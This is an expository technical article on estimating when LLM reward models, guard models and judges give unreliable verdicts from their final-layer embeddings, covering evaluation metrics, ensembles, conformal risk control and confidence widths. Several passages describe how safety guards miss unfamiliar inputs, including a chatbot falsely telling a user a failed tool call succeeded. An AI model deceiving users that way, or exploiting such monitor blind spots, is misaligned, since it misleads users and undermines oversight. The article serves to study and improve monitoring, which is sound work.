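# Using final-layer embeddings to detect unreliable judgements by language-model classifiers

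## Language-model classifiers and the embedding behind each verdict

A language-model classifier is a large language model (LLM) that returns a label, a score or a preference about a text. Developers use these classifiers to grade a chatbot's answers during training, to block dangerous requests and replies, and to compare one model with another. A classifier returns the same kind of verdict, a number or a word, for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Most LLM classifiers compute the verdict from a single vector, the final-layer embedding. Researchers disagree about whether that vector can also be used to detect when the verdict is unreliable.

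### From tokens to a score

The simplest case is a reward model, an LLM classifier trained on human comparisons of responses to give each response a single quality score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these scores to train a chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers.

Suppose the input is a question about descaling a kettle, followed by a chatbot's answer. The software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of, typically, a few thousand numbers. A stack of transformer layers then revises these vectors. Within each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. In most current LLMs, attention draws only on earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text. For that reason, *You Only Judge Once* (2026), a design for scoring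 several responses in one pass, summarizes each response by the vector at its last token. The final-layer embedding, $h$, is the last token's vector after the last layer.

What remains is a very small calculation. An ordinary language model multiplies $h$ by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary, which gives a score to each candidate for the next token. A reward model has a one-row matrix instead, a difference that forced the developers of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the insides of reward models, to rework tools built for ordinary LLMs. The single row $w$, with a constant $b$, makes up the head:

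$$r = w^\top h + b$$

*CRISP* (2026), which rewards culturally appropriate answers, uses exactly this head, and its score has no upper or lower bound. Some heads are a little larger. *BaseReward* (2025), which studies reward models for images and text, found in its experiments that a two-layer head did best and the plain linear one did worst. With either design, two inputs with the same $h$ get the same score, even if their texts differ.

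The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard training method. Annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. The model scores each response separately and assigns probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ to the first being better, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. For example, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give $\sigma(1.5)$, or about 0.82. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the annotators' choices. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a single score means little by itself. Training often changes the layers beneath the head as well. *CRISP* fine-tuned all of them, so the comparisons shaped the embeddings as well as the score.

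### Preference models, guard models and judges

A preference model takes in two responses together and returns a verdict on which is better. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built one by joining the prompt and both responses into a single input, taking the final-layer embedding at the last token, and adding a head that estimates the difference in quality. They showed the model each pair in both orders so that position would not determine the verdict. They chose this design because comparisons don't fully determine a reward model's scores, which matters when estimating uncertainty. Adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so two reward models may disagree about a score simply because they use different but equivalent scales. The difference between two responses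 to the same prompt is unaffected by such shifts.

Guard models label a conversation safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard with a linear head that runs at every token of a response, so that an application can cut the response off midway. Many other guards have no added head and write the label as a word, which *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes as the usual framing among LLM-based guards. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) covers a family that includes both kinds. The guard in *Granite Guardian* (2024) writes Yes or No as its first token, and its confidence comes from the probabilities of those tokens and their spelling variants. These probabilities still depend on the embedding $h$, because each token's score is the product of $h$ with one row of the vocabulary matrix. The difference between the scores of a single Yes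 token and a single No token is therefore again a linear function of $h$.

LLM judges write out their verdicts, often after reasoning. One widely used instruction, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces, asks the judge to compare two answers, explain briefly and then give a letter for the winner or for a tie. A program then extracts the letter. There is also a final-layer embedding when the judge writes the letter, but the input now includes the judge's reasoning, so a second run with different reasoning would produce a different vector.

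The reasoning can improve accuracy a lot. The hard portion of RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect small differences in content despite misleading differences in style. On that portion, Xu and colleagues report 78.9% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 46.6% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, then among the best reward models. Random guessing would score 50%. But a reasoning judge can take many times longer per verdict, too long to grade every answer while a chatbot trains. The classifiers fast enough to do so mostly compute a score directly from $h$.

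### Why a strange input can get a confident score

The sigmoid (or the softmax, for several labels) turns a score into a number between 0 and 1 that users commonly take as the classifier's confidence. But the linear head uses only the projection of $h$ on $w$.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows the effect. Let $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$, and let every training embedding lie within three units of the origin. An embedding at $(2, 0)$ gets a confidence of 0.88. An embedding at $(2, 50)$ is far from all the training data but also gets 0.88, because the second coordinate has zero weight. At $(20, 50)$ the confidence exceeds 0.99999999. Confidence rises as an embedding moves in the direction of $w$ and doesn't change when it moves perpendicular to $w$. The formula has no term that lowers confidence when an embedding is in an unusual location.

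Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger statement about networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. When almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number, the network's softmax confidence in some class tends to 1. This happens because a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear, up to a constant, within each. Once the scaled input is far enough out, it stays inside one region, and the gaps between the class scores widen in proportion to the distance. Confidence still tends to 1 if the softmax is rescaled afterwards.

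Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on distances to stored training points, instead give every class nearly equal probability far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) presents a later fix for overconfidence, which adds an extra class that outweighs the real ones far from the data.

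The 2018 theorem does not directly apply to LLM classifiers either. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, and even image pixels cannot, as noted in the 2018 paper. Tokens come from a fixed list, and most current LLMs rescale the last layer's vector to a roughly standard length before the head, which caps the score. Only the narrower point from the two-dimensional case still holds: $w^\top h$ contains no term for how far $h$ lies from the training embeddings.

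### Unfamiliar inputs, and two kinds of uncertainty

An input is in-distribution if it resembles the data that trained the classifier and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. For example, if a reward model was trained only on comparisons of English answers to household questions, a new pair of English answers about kettles is in-distribution. If one of those answers flatters the user's mistaken belief in a way no training answer did, the pair is near-OOD because it differs only subtly from the training data. A pair of answers in Swahili is far-OOD.

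Here, an input counts as new if it differs from the classifier's labelled training data. Swahili can therefore count as new even though the web text that trained the underlying LLM may well have included it. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) defend this choice in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, arguing that a guard model learns which behaviour counts as harmful from the later, labelled stage of training. They trained their own guards on a deliberately narrow dataset because off-the-shelf guards have been trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find an input certain to be new to them.

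Uncertainty about a verdict can be epistemic, which comes from a lack of training data, or aleatoric, which comes from disagreement or noise in the labels. More data would reduce the first but not remove the second. If annotators split evenly between two correct answers about the kettle, one terse and one chatty, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because another thousand labels would not change the split. If the two answers are in Swahili and one recommends a dangerous mixture of chemicals, any annotator who reads Swahili would choose at once. The reward model has had no such examples, so its uncertainty is epistemic, but it could return 0.5 for this pair as well as for the first.

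*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives the standard way to separate the two. Let $Y$ be 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise, let $X$ be the input, and let $\theta$ range over the models that the training data leave plausible:

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X] = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X; \theta]\big] + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X; \theta]\big]$$

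The first term is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. If two plausible models both give a probability of 0.5, the first term is zero and the whole variance of 0.25 is aleatoric. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the total variance is still 0.25, but about 0.20 of it is epistemic. The average probability is 0.5 in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from that number alone.

Xu and colleagues send doubtful pairs to a stronger judge. They expect this to help with epistemic uncertainty but not much with aleatoric uncertainty, since no judge can settle a matter on which people differ. Such disagreements also affect guard models, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* adds a third label, "controversial", for content that some safety policies would allow and others forbid.

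### Ensembles and their cost

The variance formula suggests training several classifiers, together called an ensemble, and checking whether they disagree. One rule tested in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) averages the members' scores and subtracts a multiple of their variance, so a response gets a lower score when the members disagree on it.

An ensemble requires training, storing and querying several models. Five reward models of eight billion parameters each, at two bytes per parameter, take up 80 gigabytes, compared with 16 for one. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) object that all the members must sit in memory while the chatbot trains, which limits how large each can be, and larger reward models usually work better. Some lighter ensembles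 train several small heads on one shared embedding, and others train several sets of add-on weights (LoRA adapters) for one shared LLM. Adapters save memory, but as Zhang and colleagues note, each one still has to process every response.

An ensemble's members can also be wrong on the same inputs. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments that showed this weakness. In the five-guard ensemble of Feng and colleagues, the members' scores were so closely correlated that the ensemble caught slightly fewer unforeseen failures, on average, than a single guard.

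Researchers are therefore interested in a score that needs only one model and one pass. The classifier has already computed $h$, so estimating uncertainty from $h$ alone adds very little computation. Hahami and colleagues estimate that one such method, which keeps a probability distribution over the head's weights, adds on the order of $d^2$ operations, where $d$ is the length of $h$. With $d = 4096$, a common size for an eight-billion-parameter model, that is about 17 million multiplications, roughly 0.2% of the computation the model does for a single token.

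### Four cases and three views

A classifier can be right or wrong on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The table shows the results of raising an alarm for every input that is unlike the training data, optimistically assuming a perfect measure of likeness.

| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Input familiar** | no alarm, none needed | no alarm, error missed |
| **Input unfamiliar** | false alarm | error caught |

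The fresh pair of kettle answers, correctly ranked, belongs at the top left. Lenin and colleagues give an example for the top right. Of the 144,721 unsafe responses in their first training set, 141,599 were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well in training by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. They then tested it on matched pairs, each made up of one prompt with a safe and an unsafe answer, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. The guard had learned the wrong rule even though its training data held plenty of safe answers to alarming prompts. Because such answers were familiar, even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have flagged the errors.

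The benchmark of Feng and colleagues includes unfamiliar conversations that the guard judges correctly and others that it misjudges. They machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili, a language absent from the guard's labelled data, and the guard correctly flagged none of them as unsafe. In another test set, the chatbot's call to an outside software tool fails, but the chatbot tells the user that it succeeded. Tool calls in the training data had always worked and were labelled "safe", and the guard missed almost all of these deceptions.

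Three views compete over what the final-layer embedding can contribute.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the embedding inherits general-purpose features from the LLM's broad training, while the head depends only on a limited set of comparisons. If so, an embedding far from those used to train the head is a usable warning that the score may be unreliable.

The second view is that fine-tuning makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect from their embeddings. Training pushes the classifier to separate the labels but doesn't require it to preserve other differences between inputs, so a new kind of input can end up with nearly the same embedding as a familiar one (feature collapse). Its distance from the training data is then misleadingly small.

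Proponents of the third view favour predicting errors directly. They train a small model, called an error probe, on verdicts already marked right or wrong. The probe learns to predict whether a verdict is correct from the classifier's hidden states, which are the vectors inside its layers. This method requires labelled errors but no measure of unfamiliarity.

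## How to test whether an uncertainty score finds errors

An uncertainty score ranks a classifier's verdicts by how much they need a second look. Researchers test the score on inputs whose correct labels they know. Some check whether it ranks out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs near the top, and others check whether it ranks wrong verdicts there. A score can do perfectly on the first test and worse than random guessing on the second.

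### Ten verdicts

Suppose a guard model trained on English conversations labels ten new conversations as safe or unsafe and gets three wrong. An uncertainty score ranks the four that are in Swahili as the most uncertain.

| Rank (1 = most uncertain) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | OOD | OOD | OOD | OOD | familiar | familiar | familiar | familiar | familiar | familiar |
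| Verdict | right | right | right | **wrong** | right | right | **wrong** | right | **wrong** | right |
| Error rate from this rank to rank 10 | 3/10 | 3/9 | 3/8 | 3/7 | 2/6 | 2/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0/1 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. For OOD detection, the positives are the four Swahili conversations and the negatives are the six English ones. That gives 24 pairings, and the Swahili conversation has the higher uncertainty in all of them, so the AUROC is 1.0.

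For error detection, the three wrong verdicts are the positives and the seven right ones are the negatives, which gives 21 pairs. The wrong verdict at rank 4 is more uncertain than four right ones (ranks 5, 6, 8 and 10). The wrong verdict at rank 7 is more uncertain than two right ones, and the one at rank 9 is more uncertain than one. AUROC for error is therefore 7/21, or 0.33, and reversing the order would raise it to 0.67.

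A developer who trusted the first number might have the guard abstain on all four Swahili conversations. This would remove one error and three correct verdicts, raising the error rate from 3/10 to 2/6.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) objected that most papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for image classifiers stated that their purpose was to catch the classifier's mistakes, but tested their detectors against an "outlier" label that ignored whether the classifier was right. Such a test rewards a detector for accepting familiar inputs even when the classifier gets them wrong. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that methods known to improve OOD detection or calibration did not necessarily detect errors on familiar inputs any better.

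An input can also be OOD without scoring as OOD. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a distance score measures whether an input's features are far from the training features, while a confidence score measures whether the classifier gives similar probabilities to several labels. An input from a new source may have features close to the training features and get a confident label.

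AUROC for OOD is the right measure for finding unfamiliar inputs, for example to label them and add them to the training data, but it can't replace AUROC for error.

### Counting false alarms

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Two other measures fix one end of the trade-off.

The false-positive rate at 95% recall is the share of negatives flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the positives. In the example it is 0 for OOD inputs. For errors, 95% of three means all three, so the guard has to flag ranks 1 to 9, which include six of the seven right verdicts. The false-positive rate is 86%. (Papers on OOD detection often treat the familiar inputs as the positives. The same name then refers to the share of OOD inputs that slip through when 95% of familiar ones pass.)

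Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures the share of errors a score catches when false alarms are limited to what a user can tolerate. If the guard may flag only one of the seven right verdicts, it can flag only rank 1, so its recall for errors is zero. Feng and colleagues use a much stricter limit. They set the threshold so that only 1% of safe, familiar conversations score above it, then measure the share of unsafe conversations in each test set that do. Even this limit can allow many false alarms. If one conversation in a thousand is unsafe and the monitor catches 45% of those, it raises about 22 false alarms for each unsafe conversation it catches.

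The 1% also applies only to the kind of conversation used to set the threshold. When Feng and colleagues added a distance score to their guard, the threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations flagged 98.4% of safe conversations in Swahili.

### When errors have sizes

A reward model's score for a response can be slightly or badly wrong. If reference scores exist, researchers can use Spearman's rank correlation to check whether larger errors come with higher uncertainty. It ranks the responses by error and by uncertainty, then computes an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they have no consistent relation. The measure also works for verdicts that are simply right or wrong. In the ten-verdict example, it is −0.27.

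Xu and colleagues report that their preference model's accuracy falls as its uncertainty rises, with p-values below $10^{-29}$ on one benchmark and $10^{-136}$ on the other. These p-values are strong evidence that the correlation is not zero, but they do not show that it is large, because p-values also shrink as the test set grows. With 2,985 and 11,943 comparisons, correlations of only about −0.2 would produce p-values this small.

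### Risk and coverage

If a classifier may abstain, its users care about the verdicts it keeps. Coverage is the share of verdicts kept, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, and its values are in the bottom row of the table, read from right to left. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of those ten error rates, 0.35. A random order would average 0.30, and a perfect order, with the three errors at ranks 1 to 3, would give 0.065.

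Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because it reflects both how often the classifier errs and how well the score ranks the errors, whereas AUROC for error reflects only the ranking. Some uncertainty methods also change the classifier, for instance by giving it a different head or training objective. A change that adds mistakes the score easily detects could raise AUROC while making the classifier worse.

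AURC values from different datasets are hard to compare, however, because they also depend on how often the classifier is wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, test uncertainty scores for the majority votes of panels of LLM judges and report 1 − AURC, so higher is better. Their method gets 0.796 on Chatbot Arena, where the panel is wrong 34% of the time, and a baseline gets 0.797 on LLMEval², where the panel is wrong 21% of the time. The AUROC for detecting errors is 0.696 for their method and 0.523 for the baseline. The baseline is therefore barely better than guessing at finding errors, and its high 1 − AURC comes almost entirely from the panel's lower error rate.

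AURC also gives a lot of weight to the few most confident verdicts. With ten verdicts, moving an error from the second most confident place to the most confident raises AURC by 0.10, but moving one from the least confident place to the next raises it by only 0.011. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the number of errors among the kept verdicts by the total number of verdicts, not by the number kept. Moving an error up one place then always raises the measure by the same amount, 0.01 in this example. In the paper's comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the new measure substantially changed the scores' ranking on five.

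Many papers on text generation use the prediction-rejection ratio, which places a score on a scale between random and perfect rejection. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives the formula

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

where each AUC is the area under a curve of average quality against the share rejected, and the oracle rejects the worst verdicts first. A ratio of 1 is optimal and 0 is random. Below zero, uncertainty is higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones, which *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) calls "perverse". The ten verdicts get −0.21.

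The ratio also works when quality is a matter of degree, as in translation, according to *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025). That paper computes the ratio over only the first half of the rejections, because rejecting more would be impractical in most applications. With that restriction, the ratio for the ten verdicts is −0.32, so a reader has to check which version a paper uses.

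### Calibration

Some scores are probabilities, and a confidence of 0.8 should then mean that the verdict is right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. The choice of bins can change the result. Suppose half the verdicts have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.8 and are right 60% of the time. With bins 0.1 wide, ECE is 0.2. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the underconfidence in the first half cancels the overconfidence in the second, and ECE is zero.

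The Kuiper statistic needs no bins. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, prefer it for that reason and define it as follows. Sort the verdicts by confidence, lowest first. For the $k$-th verdict, let $S_k$ be its confidence, $W_k$ its weight, and $R_k$ 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then keep a running total:

$$C_k = C_{k-1} + \frac{W_k\,(R_k - S_k)}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{Kuiper} = \max_k C_k - \min_k C_k$$

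The total starts at $C_0 = 0$, rises over a run of underconfident verdicts and falls over a run of overconfident ones. The Kuiper statistic is the difference between its highest and lowest values. In the two-group example, with all weights $W_k$ equal to 1, the total rises to 0.10 and returns to zero, so the statistic is 0.10. Radharapu and colleagues set $W_k = S_k$ to give more weight to confident verdicts, the ones a user would act on without review.

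Neither number measures how well the score separates right verdicts from wrong ones. A guard that gave all ten verdicts in the table a confidence of 0.7 would have an ECE of zero, because seven are right, but its AUROC for error would be 0.5. If it gave every right verdict 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, its AUROC would be 1.0 and its ECE about 0.29. An overconfident judge can also look well calibrated on an easy benchmark, because its high confidence matches its high accuracy there.

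ECE is also meaningless for a distance until someone fits a function that converts the distance to a probability. The Mahalanobis distances in Feng and colleagues' experiments, for example, typically ran from 50 to 100.

### Gain over random review

Uncertainty scores are often used to choose which verdicts to send to a human or a stronger model. A reviewer more accurate than the classifier will improve the results even if the cases are chosen at random, so a fair test compares the improvement from reviewing the cases the score selects with the improvement from reviewing the same number of random cases.

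Suppose a reviewer who is always right can check four of the ten verdicts. Sending the reviewer the four most uncertain verdicts corrects one error, slightly fewer than the average of 1.2 from sending four at random. If the reviewer can make mistakes, the gain also depends on whether the reviewer is right where the classifier is wrong.

Xu and colleagues make this comparison for their preference model. When they sent 24% of RewardBench's cases to a reasoning model, accuracy was 90.6% if they chose the most uncertain cases and 88.2% if they chose at random. But the uncertain cases were harder and took longer to judge, so that run took 540 seconds, against 361 for the random one. When they sent 42.5% of cases at random, which took 541 seconds, accuracy was 89.1%. Choosing by uncertainty therefore gained 1.5 points when the two methods had equal time, compared with 2.4 when they reviewed equal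 numbers of cases.

Random choice of cases can be hard to beat. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) measures a routing method's gain over random choice as a share of the best possible gain. Choosing cases with a small margin between the judge's scores captured 5% of that gain, because a small margin may just mean the prompt is hard. Asking the judge for 95% confidence intervals and choosing the cases with the widest ones captured 26%.

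### Setting a threshold, and what a guarantee covers

To use a score, a developer has to choose a threshold, usually by testing different thresholds on held-out data, which are labelled cases not used to train the classifier or the score. The simplest rule is to take the highest uncertainty threshold at which the accepted verdicts meet a target, such as an error rate of at most 10%. But the accepted verdicts in the held-out sample may contain unusually few errors by chance, so the true error rate may be higher.

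Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, replace the observed error rate with an upper confidence bound. Their LLM judges check factual answers. A judge first relies on its own knowledge, searches the web if it is too uncertain, and abstains if it is still too uncertain afterwards. For a threshold $t$ fixed in advance, let $R(t)$ be the true error rate among accepted verdicts. The Clopper–Pearson bound $\hat{R}^{\text{upper}}(t)$, computed from the number of accepted verdicts and the number of errors among them, satisfies

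$$\Pr\big(R(t) \le \hat{R}^{\text{upper}}(t)\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, four errors among 100 accepted verdicts give an upper bound of 8.9% on the error rate, and five give 10.2%, so a 10% target is met with four errors but not with five. The bound is loose for small samples. With six accepted verdicts and no errors, it is still 39%.

This is one of a family of conformal and risk-control methods. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to build sets of labels that contain the correct label with a chosen probability. Risk control extends this to other losses, including the error rate among accepted verdicts. These methods do not assume that the classifier or its uncertainty score is good, but a poor score makes the judge abstain more. When Badshah and colleagues replaced their usual score with a probe on the judge's last layer, error rates stayed within their targets, while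 coverage rose on some datasets and fell on others.

The guarantee covers only the average over accepted verdicts, so the error rate on one language or topic can be much higher. It also requires a threshold fixed in advance, whereas Badshah and colleagues search for the best pair of thresholds, one for each stage. With 1,000 held-out cases, the search can consider up to a million pairs, and some will pass by luck. A strict correction divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs, but for one judge and a 10% target, this reduced coverage on the TriviaQA benchmark from 63% to 1%. Their main results use the uncorrected search, which kept error rates at or below target on average in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. That is good evidence, but the guarantee does not cover thresholds chosen this way.

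The theorem also requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Suppose the held-out conversations are all English and 5% of the accepted verdicts are wrong. Later, a fifth of the accepted verdicts concern Swahili conversations, and 40% of those are wrong. As a result, 12% of all accepted verdicts are now wrong, but the calibration would not show the increase.

Badshah and colleagues state that changing the task, judge or answering model requires recalibration. They tested one kind of drift by repeating their web searches about three months later. On average, fewer than half of the top three pages were the same, but error rates still met their targets. This was a mild test because the questions, judge and answers stayed the same, whereas in RLHF the answering model changes with every training update.

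### Flawed reference labels

All the measures of error assume that someone knows which verdicts are wrong. In practice another model or a string-matching rule often decides.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation from a leading archive of language-processing research. Only six used human labels. The other 61 used automated labels, and 14 of those checked the labels against human judgement.

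Ilia and Aziz then measured the effect of using automated labels instead of human ones. Four language models answered 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous, and a human marked every answer right or wrong. Ilia and Aziz calculated the AUROC of seven uncertainty scores, first with the human labels and then with labels from automated methods ranging from exact matching to LLM judges. They used F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, to group the automated methods by agreement with the human as good (above 0.7), medium, or bad (below 0.3).

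Automated labels usually lowered the AUROC of the best uncertainty scores the most. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the model's stated confidence was the best of the seven scores, with an AUROC of 0.92. Good automated labels lowered that by 0.11 on average, and bad ones by 0.19. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions, bad labels nearly reversed the ranking. The score that ranked first with human labels fell to an average rank of 6.3, while the one that ranked last rose to 1.3 as its AUROC increased from 0.67 to about 0.96. Automated labelling methods with similar F1 could still produce quite different rankings.

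Suppose the reference labels for the ten verdicts wrongly mark the correct verdict at rank 1 as an error. AUROC for error rises from 0.33 to 0.54, because the mislabelled verdict has the highest uncertainty. An ideal score would rank the three real errors first and this correct verdict last, but the same wrong label would lower its AUROC from 1.0 to 0.75. The gap between the two scores therefore shrinks from 0.67 to 0.21.

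Random labelling mistakes would pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but mostly preserve the ranking of the uncertainty scores. The ranking changes when the mistakes are related to an uncertainty score. For example, Ilia and Aziz cite earlier work that found that answer length biases both some uncertainty scores and some automated labels.

Their experiment covers short factual answers, with 100 human-labelled answers for each combination of model and question type. None of the seven scores measures distance between embeddings. The problem still applies to any test that takes its labels from a model. Feng and colleagues used another model's scores to separate safe from unsafe conversations, so some of their guard's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

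Risk guarantees have the same weakness, because they bound disagreement with the reference labels. In one comparison by Badshah and colleagues, with a 15% risk target, a judge could accept 56% of its verdicts when an LLM decided which answers were correct, but none when exact matching did. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer, so the judge looks wrong more often than it is.

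Ilia and Aziz recommend collecting some human labels and checking whether the automated labels rank the uncertainty scores in the same order. In their setting, about 100 answers were enough to tell good automated labels from bad ones.

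## Measuring uncertainty in the head: confidence widths and Gaussian-process heads

A reward model can give a wrong score because the embedding $h$ omits relevant information or because the head $w$ weights the embedding wrongly. Zhang and colleagues argue that the head is the weaker part, because it learns only from the annotators' comparisons, while the embedding draws on the LLM's much broader training.

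Zhang and colleagues cite two kinds of experiment in support. In one, researchers took a network that relied on a misleading cue, froze everything below the head and retrained the head on a small dataset without the cue, which made the network much more robust. In the other, researchers fine-tuned an LLM on noisy labels from a weaker model, and it still classified very well once they fitted its head to correct labels. These experiments show that an embedding often contains more information than its current head uses. They don't show that it represents unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, training on the comparisons also changes the embedding.

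If the embedding is sound, the remaining task is to estimate how far off a linear model can be at a point unlike its training data, which is a standard problem in statistics.

### The confidence width

Suppose the right score for every response is $w_*^\top h$ for some unknown $w_*$, and training produced the estimate $\hat w$. (Ignore the head's constant, which is the same for every response.) The error in the score is then $(w_* - \hat w)^\top h$. Its possible size depends on the directions in which $\hat w$ could be wrong, and these depend on the training embeddings $h_1, \dots, h_N$. Define the matrix

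$$M = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i h_i^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number that makes $M$ invertible. For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top M v = \lambda + \sum_i (v^\top h_i)^2$. This is large if many training embeddings extend far in the direction $v$, and it is only $\lambda$ if none do.

The theory of linear models gives a region that contains $w_*$ with high probability, $(w_* - \hat w)^\top M (w_* - \hat w) \le \beta^2$. The region is narrow in well-covered directions and wide in the others. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this limit on the weights into a limit on the score:

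$$|(w_* - \hat w)^\top h| \;\le\; \sqrt{(w_* - \hat w)^\top M (w_* - \hat w)}\;\sqrt{h^\top M^{-1} h} \;\le\; \beta\sqrt{h^\top M^{-1} h} \;=\; U(h)$$

$U(h)$ is the confidence width. Zhang and colleagues use it as the uncertainty of a reward model's score, writing $b$ for $\beta$ and $e$ for $h$.

For example, suppose there are 99 training embeddings, all at $(1, 0)$, and $\lambda = 1$. Then $M$ is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1. The first weight can be wrong by at most $\beta/10$, but the second can be wrong by as much as $\beta$, because every training embedding has a second coordinate of zero. Without the factor $\beta$, the width is 0.1 at $(1, 0)$ and 1 at the unfamiliar embedding $(0, 1)$.

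At $(0, 0.1)$, however, the width is 0.1 again, so a short embedding in a direction absent from the training data gets the same width as the training data. This is correct as a limit on the error of a linear score, because even a badly wrong weight changes the score little when the head multiplies it by 0.1. But the width is a poor measure of unfamiliarity, and it is always zero at the origin.

Very short embeddings should be rare, because most current LLMs rescale $h$. A likelier problem is an embedding of normal length with a small unfamiliar component. At $(0.995, 0.1)$, the width is 0.14, barely above the 0.1 for familiar data. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.01 would raise this width to 1.0 but leave the width at $(1, 0)$ at 0.1. The method's sensitivity to small unfamiliar components therefore depends heavily on $\lambda$, which the developer chooses.

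### What the theorem assumes

A reward model is a deep network trained on comparisons, so the argument for linear models does not apply directly. Zhang and colleagues prove a version for reward models by assuming that the network is infinitely wide and that its neural tangent kernel matrix is positive definite. The neural tangent kernel measures how similarly two inputs' outputs respond to a small change in the network's weights. In an infinitely wide network it stays essentially fixed during training, so the network behaves like a linear model. Positive definiteness means that no training input's response to such changes is a combination of the others'. Real LLMs are not infinitely wide, but Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on fine-tuning language models made similar assumptions and got useful results.

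The theorem shows that, with probability $1 - \delta$, the gap between the true and estimated scores is at most $U(h)$ plus a constant. The constant bounds the error from the layers beneath the head. Zhang and colleagues drop it because it is the same for every response and so can't affect their ranking. But the actual error from those layers may be large for one response and small for another, and $U$ would not reflect the difference. The theorem therefore doesn't show that most of the error lies in the head.

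The multiplier $\beta$ is also hard to determine. For comparisons, the proof divides by the smallest slope of the sigmoid near the true weights. The slope is 0.25 where the model gives a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 where it gives 0.99, so confident predictions can make $\beta$ very large. Zhang and colleagues try values of 1, 5, 10 and 15 for $\beta^2$ instead of computing it, and keep the one that works best when they train a chatbot. The width is therefore a score for ranking responses, not an interval with known coverage.

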